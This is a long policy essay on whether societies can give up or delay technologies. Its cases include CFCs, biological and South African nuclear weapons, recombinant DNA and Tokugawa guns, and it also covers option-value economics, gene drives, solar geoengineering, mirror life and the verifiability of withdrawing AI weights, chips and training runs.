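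In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Ethics boards had approved such trials for dozens of diseases, but AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) reports that the first one for Covid-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. Heninger estimates that quicker challenge trials could have made the vaccines available two months earlier. This assumes that preparation for the trials, which usually takes 12 to 18 months, would have been finished by July 2020. He attributes the delay to the boards' incentives, since people blame a board that approves a harmful study but rarely praise one that approves a useful one.

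Rick Korzekwa, also of AI Impacts, thinks the main reason to doubt all three cases is that the gains were spread widely. A power company, he notes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023), earns nothing from the lung damage it prevents by replacing coal. A benefit worth a trillion dollars to the world may be a much smaller temptation to anyone able to act.

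### Chlorofluorocarbons

AI Impacts lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a case still to investigate, but atmospheric scientists have studied them closely. Thomas Midgley, a chemist who had also worked on leaded petrol, helped develop them in the late 1920s as safer fluids for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and to make insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

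In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required cuts in CFCs. Later amendments required a phase-out, with more time for developing countries and a fund to help them pay. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and had opposed regulation for years. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements.

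According to *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021*, countries reported that by 2010 they had ended production of CFC-11, which foam makers had used, for uses that release the gas. The amount in the atmosphere later declined more slowly than it should have if nobody was making it. Most monitoring stations showed falling emissions from their own regions, but two in East Asia, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, recorded spikes whenever polluted air passed over. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that these spikes grew after 2012.

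Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced 40% to 60% of the worldwide rise to eastern China. The team used weather data to simulate how plumes travelled and compared the results with the stations' measurements, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes. The best match was an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and the area around them.

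The gas might instead have been leaking from old foam and refrigerators. *Joint inference of CFC lifetimes and banks suggests previously unidentified emissions* explains that nobody knows exactly how fast old equipment leaks or how long the gas lasts in the air, so any estimate of illegal emissions is uncertain. But the region was also giving off more carbon tetrachloride, a chemical used to make CFC-11, which suggested new production. The measurements could not identify the industry responsible. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* mentions earlier reports that Chinese foam makers were using the gas, and says Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) found that by 2019 the region's emissions had fallen to their earlier level or lower.

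The protocol therefore reversed most of the production and use of CFCs, but people still know how to make them. Companies can still legally produce CFCs as an ingredient of other chemicals, provided they use them up in the process, according to *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions* adds that some equipment made before the ban may last for decades, and that the gases stay in the atmosphere for decades or centuries. There are signs that the ozone layer is recovering. Enforcement has been less successful with carbon tetrachloride. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated from about 12,000 air samples that eastern China was still releasing 7,600 tonnes a year, more than a decade after the phase-out of uses that release it.

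### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which it had been developing since the Second World War. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. The army destroyed its stocks, and part of its main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research site. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons were much use to a country that already had nuclear ones. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and a cheap means of mass killing would be more useful to poor countries than to the United States. Renouncing biological weapons also helped prepare the way for a treaty.

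That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but it set up no inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

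The programme came close to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. President Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson and colleagues investigated on the spot and traced where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published in 1994, reports that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory and that livestock had died further along the same line.

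Secret weapons work was harder to detect than illegal CFC production, because CFC-11 drifted over monitoring stations every year, whereas a well-run weapons laboratory releases nothing. Outsiders learned about the Soviet programme through an accident and from people who left it, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for well over a decade. Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme, but the US government has since said that Russia still has an offensive one, which Russia denies.

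The United States got rid of its biological weapons and the organisation that made them, but the knowledge remained, partly because researchers need much of it to develop vaccines and other defences. A Senate inquiry revealed in 1975 that the CIA had also kept about eleven grams of shellfish poison that it should have destroyed.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and given them up. It had six finished bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. All had a simple design that used highly enriched uranium. De Klerk had them dismantled, and South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons. In March 1993, he told parliament for the first time that the bombs had existed.

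South Africa's nuclear bombs had lost most of their purpose by the time it gave them up. The government had built them when it feared a Soviet-backed attack, but now Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. None of the country's neighbours had nuclear weapons. South Africa also wanted to end its diplomatic isolation. Some people suspect that the white government did not want to hand the weapons to a future black-led one. If so, the case is a poor guide to how governments that expect to stay in power would act.

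Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could check de Klerk's account because every bomb had needed enriched uranium, which is easier to track than knowledge, and all of it had come from one small plant. They compared the plant's operating records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

The South African government destroyed its nuclear weapons and their design documents, but it kept the uranium and later used some of it to make medical isotopes. Its engineers and suppliers also kept what they had learned. In 2004, South African police found equipment for a Libyan uranium enrichment plant at an engineering works south of Johannesburg. Some of the men charged had earlier supplied South Africa's own nuclear programme. South Africa has stayed disarmed for 35 years. Without practice, it would probably have to relearn much of the work of building a weapon,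 for the reasons MacKenzie and Spinardi gave, though it would not need to enrich uranium first.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

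In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the estimated risk, but ruled out some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them a few years later as experience suggested that the dangers had been overestimated.

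The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but the field was small, the people asking for restraint were among its leaders, and a scientist who ignored them would have had trouble publishing or winning grants. Waiting seven months was also a small sacrifice, because researchers could do other experiments in the meantime and lost no more than rivals who also waited.

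Compliance became harder as the stakes rose. In 1977, during a race to clone the gene for insulin, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the material when they learned of the mistake. By then biologists were founding companies, and human insulin made by bacteria was on sale by the early 1980s. The pause delayed commitment to the technology until people had rules for it, but it did not reverse anything, and most of its organisers had not wanted it to.

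### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long period of civil war. Japanese smiths copied them within a few years, and by the end of the century the country's armies were using them in very large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately went back to the sword. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who took power in 1603, required gunsmiths to be licensed and cut their orders until few guns were being made. Perrin thought that the warrior class disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a swordsman from a distance, and that Japan could act on this dislike because it was an island and hard to invade. He took this as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon.

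Historians of Japan have disputed most of this. The shoguns restricted guns but never abolished them, and regional lords kept them in their arsenals for two centuries. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), shows that guns were common in farming villages, where people used them to drive off boar and deer. Peace also explains much of the decline, without any appeal to a love of swords. After the government put down a rebellion at Shimabara in 1638, Japan had no major war for more than two hundred years, so it had less reason to buy guns.

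Even with these corrections, Japan did restrain firearms to some extent. Licensing kept production in a few places where the shogunate could supervise it, and Japanese guns changed little while European ones improved. This was possible because the shoguns had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese lords hurried to buy and make modern weapons. Maas's essay describes the episode as a 250-year firearms ban, which matches Perrin's account rather than the historians'.

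### What the cases have in common

| Case | What people reversed or delayed | Means | Duration | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Most production and use | Treaty, substitutes, trade limits, aid | Worldwide since 2010, with illegal production in the 2010s | Formula, legal production as an ingredient, old equipment, gas in the air |
| US biological weapons | Stocks and the weapons programme | Presidential order, then a treaty | Since 1969 | Scientific knowledge and defensive research |
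| Soviet biological weapons | Very little before 1992 | Treaty without inspections | Broken from the start | A large secret programme |
| South African nuclear weapons | Bombs and the organisation that made them | Government decision, then inspection | Since 1991 | Enriched uranium and people's skills |
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments | Appeal by leading scientists | About seven months | The whole technique |
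| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | Large-scale use in war, and most improvement | Peace and licensing | About two centuries | Guns, gunsmiths and village use |

The successes all reversed or delayed commitments.

Societies gave up technologies more easily where people had another way to get what they wanted. Refrigerators could run on other fluids and cars on unleaded petrol, and the United States still had nuclear weapons after it gave up biological ones. It also helped if only a few producers had to agree. A handful of chemical companies dominated the CFC market, and one government controlled all of South Africa's nuclear bombs. Where production needed a scarce input, such as enriched uranium, inspectors could measure that input. Most of those who gave up a technology also had little to gain by keeping it or, like DuPont, had found something else to sell.

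These conditions are not always necessary. The recombinant DNA pause held briefly without inspectors or any scarce material. Germany gave up nuclear power even though doing so cost billions and the companies that owned its reactors had a great deal to lose. Pfizer and Moderna could have earned billions more from an earlier vaccine. Korzekwa attributes cases like these to strong social norms, backed by regulators who do not share in the profits. A company that infected volunteers without regulators' permission might lose its standing in medicine, which could hurt it more than a fine.

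The conditions are not sufficient either. Foam makers had legal substitutes for CFC-11, but someone still made it. The monitoring stations did not prevent the cheating, but they made it possible to find and stop. The Soviet programme shows that a state may cheat when it sees a military advantage and expects nobody to check. Since the pattern comes mainly from cases where restraint worked, some of its features may be just as common where restraint failed. Testing that would require a matching set of failures, which neither collection has.

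Korzekwa gives another reason restraint can last. Producers usually learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when opposition and new rules began to reduce reactor construction, and builders lost the chance to learn from experience. High costs then discouraged further building. This is roughly the reverse of lock-in, because the decline in building reinforced itself.

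### Why nobody can give a success rate

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens, because they miss many of the arms races that never started. Weapons that were built appear in museums and history books, whereas a rejected proposal may survive only in a file, and some files are still secret. People also explain the rejection by assuming that the weapon would never have worked.

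It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and count a technology as deliberately held back when it was not. Maas writes that American drivers abandoned electric cars early in the twentieth century because they came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Some readers objected that batteries were too weak, and became good enough only with the lithium-ion cells of recent decades. Others replied that the two explanations overlap, because people thought of electric cars as women's cars partly because they had a short range and did not need to be cranked by hand. Even so, drivers who choose the car that goes further are not restraining themselves. Maas also lists the flying shuttle, a weaving device, as a delay of five thousand years, but people could not have declined to use it before anyone had thought of it.

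Writers who want to show that technology can be stopped often overcount by including technologies that failed on their own. Morrison (2025), a novelist's essay on AI, begins with battery-powered taxis that ran in London in 1897 and vanished within two years. By the essay's own account, they were expensive, unreliable and slower than horses. It groups them with asbestos and thalidomide, which worked well enough to sell and which governments restricted because they did harm. Only asbestos and thalidomide are evidence that people can give up something they still want.

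A stricter list would include a case only if the technology worked or probably would have, a person or government able to develop it stood to gain, and they decided against it for some other reason. AI Impacts' rule comes close to this. Applying such a test to Maas's 160 candidates would take years of work in archives, and nobody knows how many would pass. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of technologies that people considered and then went ahead with, which the test could not provide.

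Nuclear weapons come closest to allowing a count of how often countries give up a technology, because historians have looked hard for every country that tried to get them. Maas counts between 31 and 38 programmes that countries undertook or considered. Nine countries have the weapons today, so if each programme belonged to a different country, between 71% and 76% ended without a lasting arsenal. But many of those governments had only considered the idea. Of the ten countries that built a bomb, only South Africa gave it up, a rate of 10%, and the world as a whole has not given up nuclear weapons.

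Leaded petrol, CFCs and South Africa's nuclear bombs all worked, and people gave them up while they still knew how to make them. These examples don't show how often attempts to give up a technology succeed.

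## How irreversibility is used as an argument in technology policy

People deciding about a new technology often base their arguments on what they could not undo later. They use irreversibility to support quite different policies, and the argument for each policy also depends on other premises.

| Argument | What is supposed to be irreversible | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Do not start, because nobody can undo it | The harm that would follow | The harm is serious and likely enough to outweigh the lost benefits, and holding back prevents it because nobody else goes ahead |
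| It is too late to stop, so adapt | The activity, or the harm it has done | Stopping now would prevent little further harm or cost more than it saved, and people are able to adapt |
| Get there first, because the lead will last | The winner's advantage | Someone will get there anyway, rivals cannot catch up, and the winner does not share the danger |

Permanent harm from a technology does not prove that it is too late to stop using it. By the 1970s, leaded petrol had contaminated soil for generations to come, but burning less of it after that still reduced people's exposure.

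Anyone who argues for developing a technology before rivals do has to explain why the lead would last. If they also claim that knowledge spreads too fast for a ban to work, they cannot assume that rivals will stay ignorant. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years. A lead in factories, customers or trained staff may last longer than a lead in knowledge.

### The value of waiting

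Economists have worked out when it is worth delaying an irreversible decision. The standard source is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Their example, which Sunstein (2008) retells in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, is a virgin redwood forest that officials can either keep for recreation or open to loggers. If they keep it, they can still log it later, but they cannot undo logging. Arrow and Fisher argued that officials who do not yet know what the forest is worth should count losing the ability to choose later as a cost of logging. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar conclusion about a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. It showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they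 are indifferent to risk.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a government can deploy a technology now or wait a year. Deploying now brings a benefit of 10 in the first year. After that, the technology is equally likely to turn out well, with a benefit of 80, or badly, with a loss of 60.

| What the government does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
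| Deploys now and cannot withdraw | 10 + ½ × 80 − ½ × 60 | 20 |
| Waits, learns the outcome, then decides | ½ × 80 + ½ × 0 | 40 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then deploys | ½ × 80 − ½ × 60 | 10 |
| Deploys now and can withdraw freely | 10 + ½ × 80 + ½ × 0 | 50 |

Waiting is worth 40, twice as much as deploying now, because the government gives up the first year's benefit but avoids a 50% chance of losing 60. If the government compared deploying now only with never deploying, it would go ahead, since 20 is more than zero.

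Waiting is worth 40 if the government learns the outcome and 10 if it does not. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) defines the quasi-option value as the difference, here 30, which is the value of learning to a government that has decided to wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, uses the same term for how much more waiting is worth than the best immediate commitment, here a gain of 20. The two figures measure different things, but both support waiting.

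If the government could withdraw the technology freely, it should deploy at once, because deploying would be worth 50 and waiting 40. The case for waiting therefore depends on irreversibility as well as danger. But withdrawal usually costs something. If it cost 20 and the government needed it half the time, deploying now would be worth 40, the same as waiting. A government therefore needs to know how much withdrawal would cost, as well as whether it is possible.

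The case for waiting also depends on learning something by waiting. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers cases in which people can learn only by making the irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms. There may then be no reason to wait. In the example above, a government that will learn nothing by waiting should deploy now, because it would get 20 instead of 10. It might do better still with a small trial that it can reverse.

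Waiting can also close off a choice. If the opportunity has a probability q of disappearing during the year, waiting is worth 40(1 − q). At q = 0.3, waiting is worth 28, compared with 20 for deploying now, so the government should still wait. The two options are equal at q = 0.5, and above that the government should deploy now.

The example involves an all-or-nothing choice, for which the economics is fairly settled. When people can also choose how much to invest, uncertainty does not always favour holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that uncertainty favours holding back in more cases than economists had recognised, but finds exceptions, such as when people are very reluctant to trade consumption now for consumption later.

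### Irreversible losses on both sides

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This might mean spending money or accepting a delay. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes what regulators give up as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in.

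Sunstein also recognizes the main difficulty with his principle, which is that every loss is irreversible in some respect because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working cannot get the afternoon back. If a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, people lose the use of that oil during those years. A rule against all irreversible losses would therefore forbid both acting and not acting.

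Regulation also has irreversible costs. If a government makes power stations install equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, their owners cannot recover the money. The OECD chapter notes that climate policy involves both the unrecoverable cost of cutting emissions and the irreversible warming that happens without cuts. Anthony Fisher, who co-wrote the redwood example, concluded that in the abstract it is unclear whether a government should invest in cuts sooner or later. Sunstein thinks there is good reason to invest more, but he bases this on the likely size of the losses because irreversibility alone would not decide the matter.

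Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the technology, and they may be the people least able to bear the delay. Sunstein points out that some risks of genetic engineering are irreversible, but poor countries probably have the most to gain from it. American courts have faced similar conflicts. Some used to presume that they should halt a project if officials had not properly studied its environmental effects, but they made an exception when halting it would do irreparable harm, such as when closing a logging road would prevent the removal of diseased trees and let the infection spread.

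### Which irreversible losses deserve extra weight

A loss should be serious as well as irreversible before it justifies special precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein notes, but it doesn't call for a special policy. The United Nations climate convention refers to "serious or irreversible damage", which taken literally would include trivial permanent losses.

Permanence makes a harm larger because more people suffer it for longer. If an analyst adds up the damage over every future year and then increases the total because the damage is permanent, the analyst counts the permanence twice. Option value is a separate reason for caution that applies when people are likely to learn something that would change their decision and an early commitment would prevent them from acting on it.

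Sunstein also argues for caution because some losses have no substitute, a reason that does not depend on learning. People who mourn an extinct species do not think of it as equivalent to a sum of money, even if they would have paid only a limited amount to save it. This helps explain why such losses matter, but as Sunstein admits, it does not establish how much a regulator should spend on preventing them. There is also a strong case for giving extra weight to losses that would leave people unable to correct later mistakes. The collapse of a society could do this, whereas a society that destroys a forest can still learn from the error.

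A commitment can deserve weight in a decision even before it causes physical harm. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to report any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, reasoned that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have built, so an environmental study may come too late to change their minds. He concluded that courts should consider this when deciding whether to stop work early. Like Collingridge, Breyer wanted decision-makers to be able to respond to what they learned.

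Flexibility is not always desirable, however. Sunstein observes that people sometimes gain by binding themselves in advance, for example by adopting a constitution. Similarly, countries that agree to ban a dangerous technology may trust one another more if the agreement is hard to leave.

### Gene drives

A gene drive is a genetic change that an animal passes on to more than the usual half of its offspring. In the most discussed kind, the inserted DNA produces CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the insert, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. If copying always worked and the insert didn't harm its carriers, a drive present on 1% of the relevant chromosomes in a freely mixing population would reach 92% after eight generations. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay around 1%.

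Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young African children. In 2018, Kyrou and colleagues reported that a drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile had wiped out caged populations within eleven generations. Nobody has reported releasing such a drive in the wild.

The fear is that the effects would be irreversible. The knowledge has been public for more than a decade, and a laboratory can stop its own work, but nobody could collect the descendants of mosquitoes released in the wild. Those descendants could also spread to countries that had never agreed to the release.

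Esvelt and colleagues (2014), in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, proposed a remedy called a reversal drive, which would spread through the population after the first drive and overwrite it. Researchers have since made one drive overwrite another in laboratory yeast. However, a reversal drive would leave some engineered DNA in the population and might not undo ecological changes that had already happened. It could not work if the first drive had already wiped out the population. Modelling by Vella and colleagues (2017) also suggested that the two drives might persist side by side. A reversal drive might limit the damage from a mistake, but releasing it would also be irreversible.

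It is hard to test a gene drive designed to spread before deciding whether to release it, because a small field trial could turn into a full release. Researchers can learn a good deal from caged mosquitoes, but not how a whole ecosystem would respond. One answer is to use drives designed to stop spreading on their own. In a "daisy-chain" drive, several inserts each help the next one to spread, but nothing helps the first, so it gradually disappears and the others stop spreading in turn. If such a drive works as designed, a trial of it should leave more choices open.

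People who oppose any release also have to consider the deaths that delay could allow. If a successful gene drive would prevent a tenth of malaria deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60,000 more deaths. Nobody has yet shown that a drive would prevent that many, so this supports faster research and careful trials more than immediate release. Even preparatory work can meet resistance. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's government suspended the research project Target Malaria, which had released genetically modified mosquitoes without a gene drive there.

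### Solar geoengineering

Opponents of cooling the Earth with reflective particles often object to research as well as use. In *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996), the philosopher Dale Jamieson warned that a research programme can create a community of researchers with an interest in promoting the technology they study. Critics fear that small experiments will lead to larger ones, then to a permanent organisation, and eventually to use. At this stage, they fear that the process will be irreversible in practice, because of something like the momentum Hughes described.

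Anyone making a slippery-slope argument must explain why people who take an early step would find it hard to refuse a later one. A research community's interests are a plausible reason, but the historical evidence for this is limited. From 1993 to 2009, scientists added iron to the sea in about a dozen experiments to make algae absorb carbon dioxide. Governments responded by restricting the practice, and no industry developed from it. Opponents also stopped early outdoor experiments on solar geoengineering. However, these projects were all small, so they are weak evidence about a programme with thousands of staff.

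Research may be worthwhile even if it could lead to deployment whatever it finds. Suppose that a bad outcome in the earlier example were worth −200 instead of −60. Deploying after the research regardless of its findings would be worth −60 on average, whereas deploying only after good news would still be worth 40. If research has a probability s of leading to deployment regardless of its findings, it is worth 40 − 100s, which is better than abandoning the idea if s is below 40%. This assumes that nobody would deploy the technology without research. If someone might, there is more reason to do the research.

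Once large-scale spraying had begun, stopping it could be dangerous. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a few years, but carbon dioxide lasts much longer. If spraying had been masking 1°C of warming and then stopped, most of that warming could return within a decade or two, a rapid rebound that scientists call termination shock. At 0.2°C a decade, the same warming would take fifty years, which would give people and wildlife more time to adapt. So although the cooling itself is fairly easy to reverse, the practice becomes hard to abandon because of the gases people have added in the meantime.

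*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that the danger of sudden warming after spraying stops is smaller than people often suppose. Countries would have some months to resume spraying before much warming occurred, and they could keep spare equipment for the purpose. They could also end a programme gradually. These are good answers to an equipment failure or an attack on one base, but a war that kept every capable country from spraying for years would be harder to guard against.

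Those who favour research argue that warming, too, could cause irreversible losses. Traeger's examples include ice sheets, coral reefs and the Amazon. If solar geoengineering could save some of these, and research took decades, refusing to start the research would risk losing that opportunity. The fear of termination shock is a strong reason not to begin large-scale spraying without a plan for ending it, but a much weaker reason not to study the technique.

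### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins are left-handed, and natural DNA is right-handed. Chemists can already make some of these molecules in reversed form. Mirror life would be an organism built entirely from reversed molecules, most plausibly a bacterium at first. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, recounts that 38 scientists warned of the dangers in December 2024. They published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded making such an organism as a long-term goal but changed their minds when they analysed the risks.

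Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Natural predators might also be unable to control it. The scientists thought creating one was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of ten to thirty years.

People fear that both the effects of creating mirror organisms and the spread of knowledge about how to make them could be irreversible. A mirror bacterium that spread through soil and living hosts might be impossible to remove. *Mirror Life*, from the American research organisation RAND, adds that once a viable organism exists, the knowledge needed to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. But giving up mirror organisms now would require no phase-out, because no industry or public service depends on them.

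The argument for not starting is stronger here than in the other two disputes because society would give up little by holding back. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs that last longer in the body, and chemists can make them without creating an organism. Scientists can also learn more while they wait by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

The danger from mirror organisms remains uncertain. Nobody has observed one, and The Straits Times notes that one would find fewer nutrients it could use. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British scientific advisers also saw reasons for doubt, because reversed molecules might make it harder for a mirror bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The most direct way to settle the question would be to make the organism and expose living things to it. Charlier's case for acting in order to learn is weak here because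 the experiment could cause the catastrophe and the organism promises little benefit.

There is also little reason to be the first to create mirror life, because the winner would share the danger, as in the second version of the racing game. In its July 2026 strategy, RAND warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Some scientists might still go ahead because they think they can control the risk, and a government might wrongly expect to control mirror bacteria as a weapon. RAND advises the United States to work with China and be open about research, because excluding rivals could provoke a race.

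Up to mid-2026, most of the response to the risks of mirror life came from scientists and advisers. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) said that governments had not yet set out policies. KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board issued a warning that year, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the risks. The Straits Times called for global rules, limits on work to create mirror life, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

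Any such rules would have to specify how close researchers may come to creating a mirror organism. One difficult case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could make large mirror proteins for medicine, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

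## Which parts of AI development can be undone

Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, so scientists who decide not to make one have nothing to withdraw. AI developers, by contrast, have already published methods, trained models, filled data centres with chips and sold products that people use every day. Companies and governments could withdraw some of this, but would often struggle to prove to a rival that they had.

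| Layer | What withdrawal would require | Whether outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Published algorithms | Everyone forgetting them and destroying every record | No |
| Trained weights | Deleting every copy, including backups and stolen copies | No known method |
| Chips and factories | Finding the chips and switching them off, and supervising or closing the factories | Mostly, for factories and large data centres, but much less for scattered chips |
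| Training runs | Stopping the program | Only with access to the chips or the company's records |
| Deployed products | Switching off the service | Customers can see that it has gone, but not whether the company still uses the model |
| Social dependence | Users, employers and investors finding alternatives | Yes, though the change would be slow |

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which advocates restraint, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize. He imagines an international agreement with a compute threshold, a legal limit on the computation used to train a model. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict research that would make the limit less effective. People could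 keep using today's models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help develop a model that could, or be modified to do either.

### Algorithms and weights

Published algorithms, the methods for training and running models, cannot be withdrawn, for the same reason as any other disclosed knowledge. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. A government could still restrict new research. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might work because few people can advance the most capable models. It would work much less well if AI systems could do the research themselves.

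A company can delete weights that it has kept to itself. If nobody has stolen a copy, the model is then gone, and anyone who wants it back must pay to train it again. But it is difficult to prove to someone else that no copy remains. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also produces many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save its weights at intervals. Even if a tamper-proof log recorded every copy, someone might extract the weights from the hardware by measuring signals such as its power use. The developer, whom inspectors would need to check, could do this more easily than a thief. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

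Inspectors in South Africa had an easier task than inspectors tracking copies of an AI model would, because uranium can't be copied. If inspectors account for 99% of a country's enriched uranium, the missing 1% may be too little for a bomb, but a single missing copy of a model works as well as the others did.

### Training a model and running it

Barnett writes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation) to train, but only a few to run. If a model took 50,000 GPUs to train and 8 to run, the same chips could then run 6,250 copies at once. A secret copy running on a machine that fits in a cupboard would be harder for inspectors to find than a secret training run, which would need a huge building and electricity supply. Barnett thinks governments should stop dangerous models from being trained, because controlling them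 afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters.

Developers can already make some models more capable by letting them run for longer on each problem. If a model became dangerous only when run this way, governments would have to monitor its use as well as its training. However, running it for long enough might require a large cluster, which governments would already be monitoring.

Chips are easier to control than weights because each one has to be manufactured. A small number of factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and they depend on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print circuits. Governments could record new chips as they leave the factory and require that they transmit their location. Most existing AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres. The rest is harder to find, especially if smugglers have moved it or it is in military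 buildings that a government will not open to inspectors. If the world had ten million AI chips and inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for the largest training run in Barnett's range.

A company can stop a training run immediately and usually resume it later from the last saved weights. A foreign government that wanted to verify the stop would need a way to tell training from ordinary use, preferably without seeing what customers were doing. Barnett says such monitoring has not advanced far beyond prototypes. As a last resort, countries could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but those countries would then lose the use of existing models too. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite distrusting each other.

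### How a compute threshold wears away

A compute threshold works only while dangerous models need more computation than it allows, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a constant rate within that range, it would fall a thousandfold in about 1.7 to 6.3 years.

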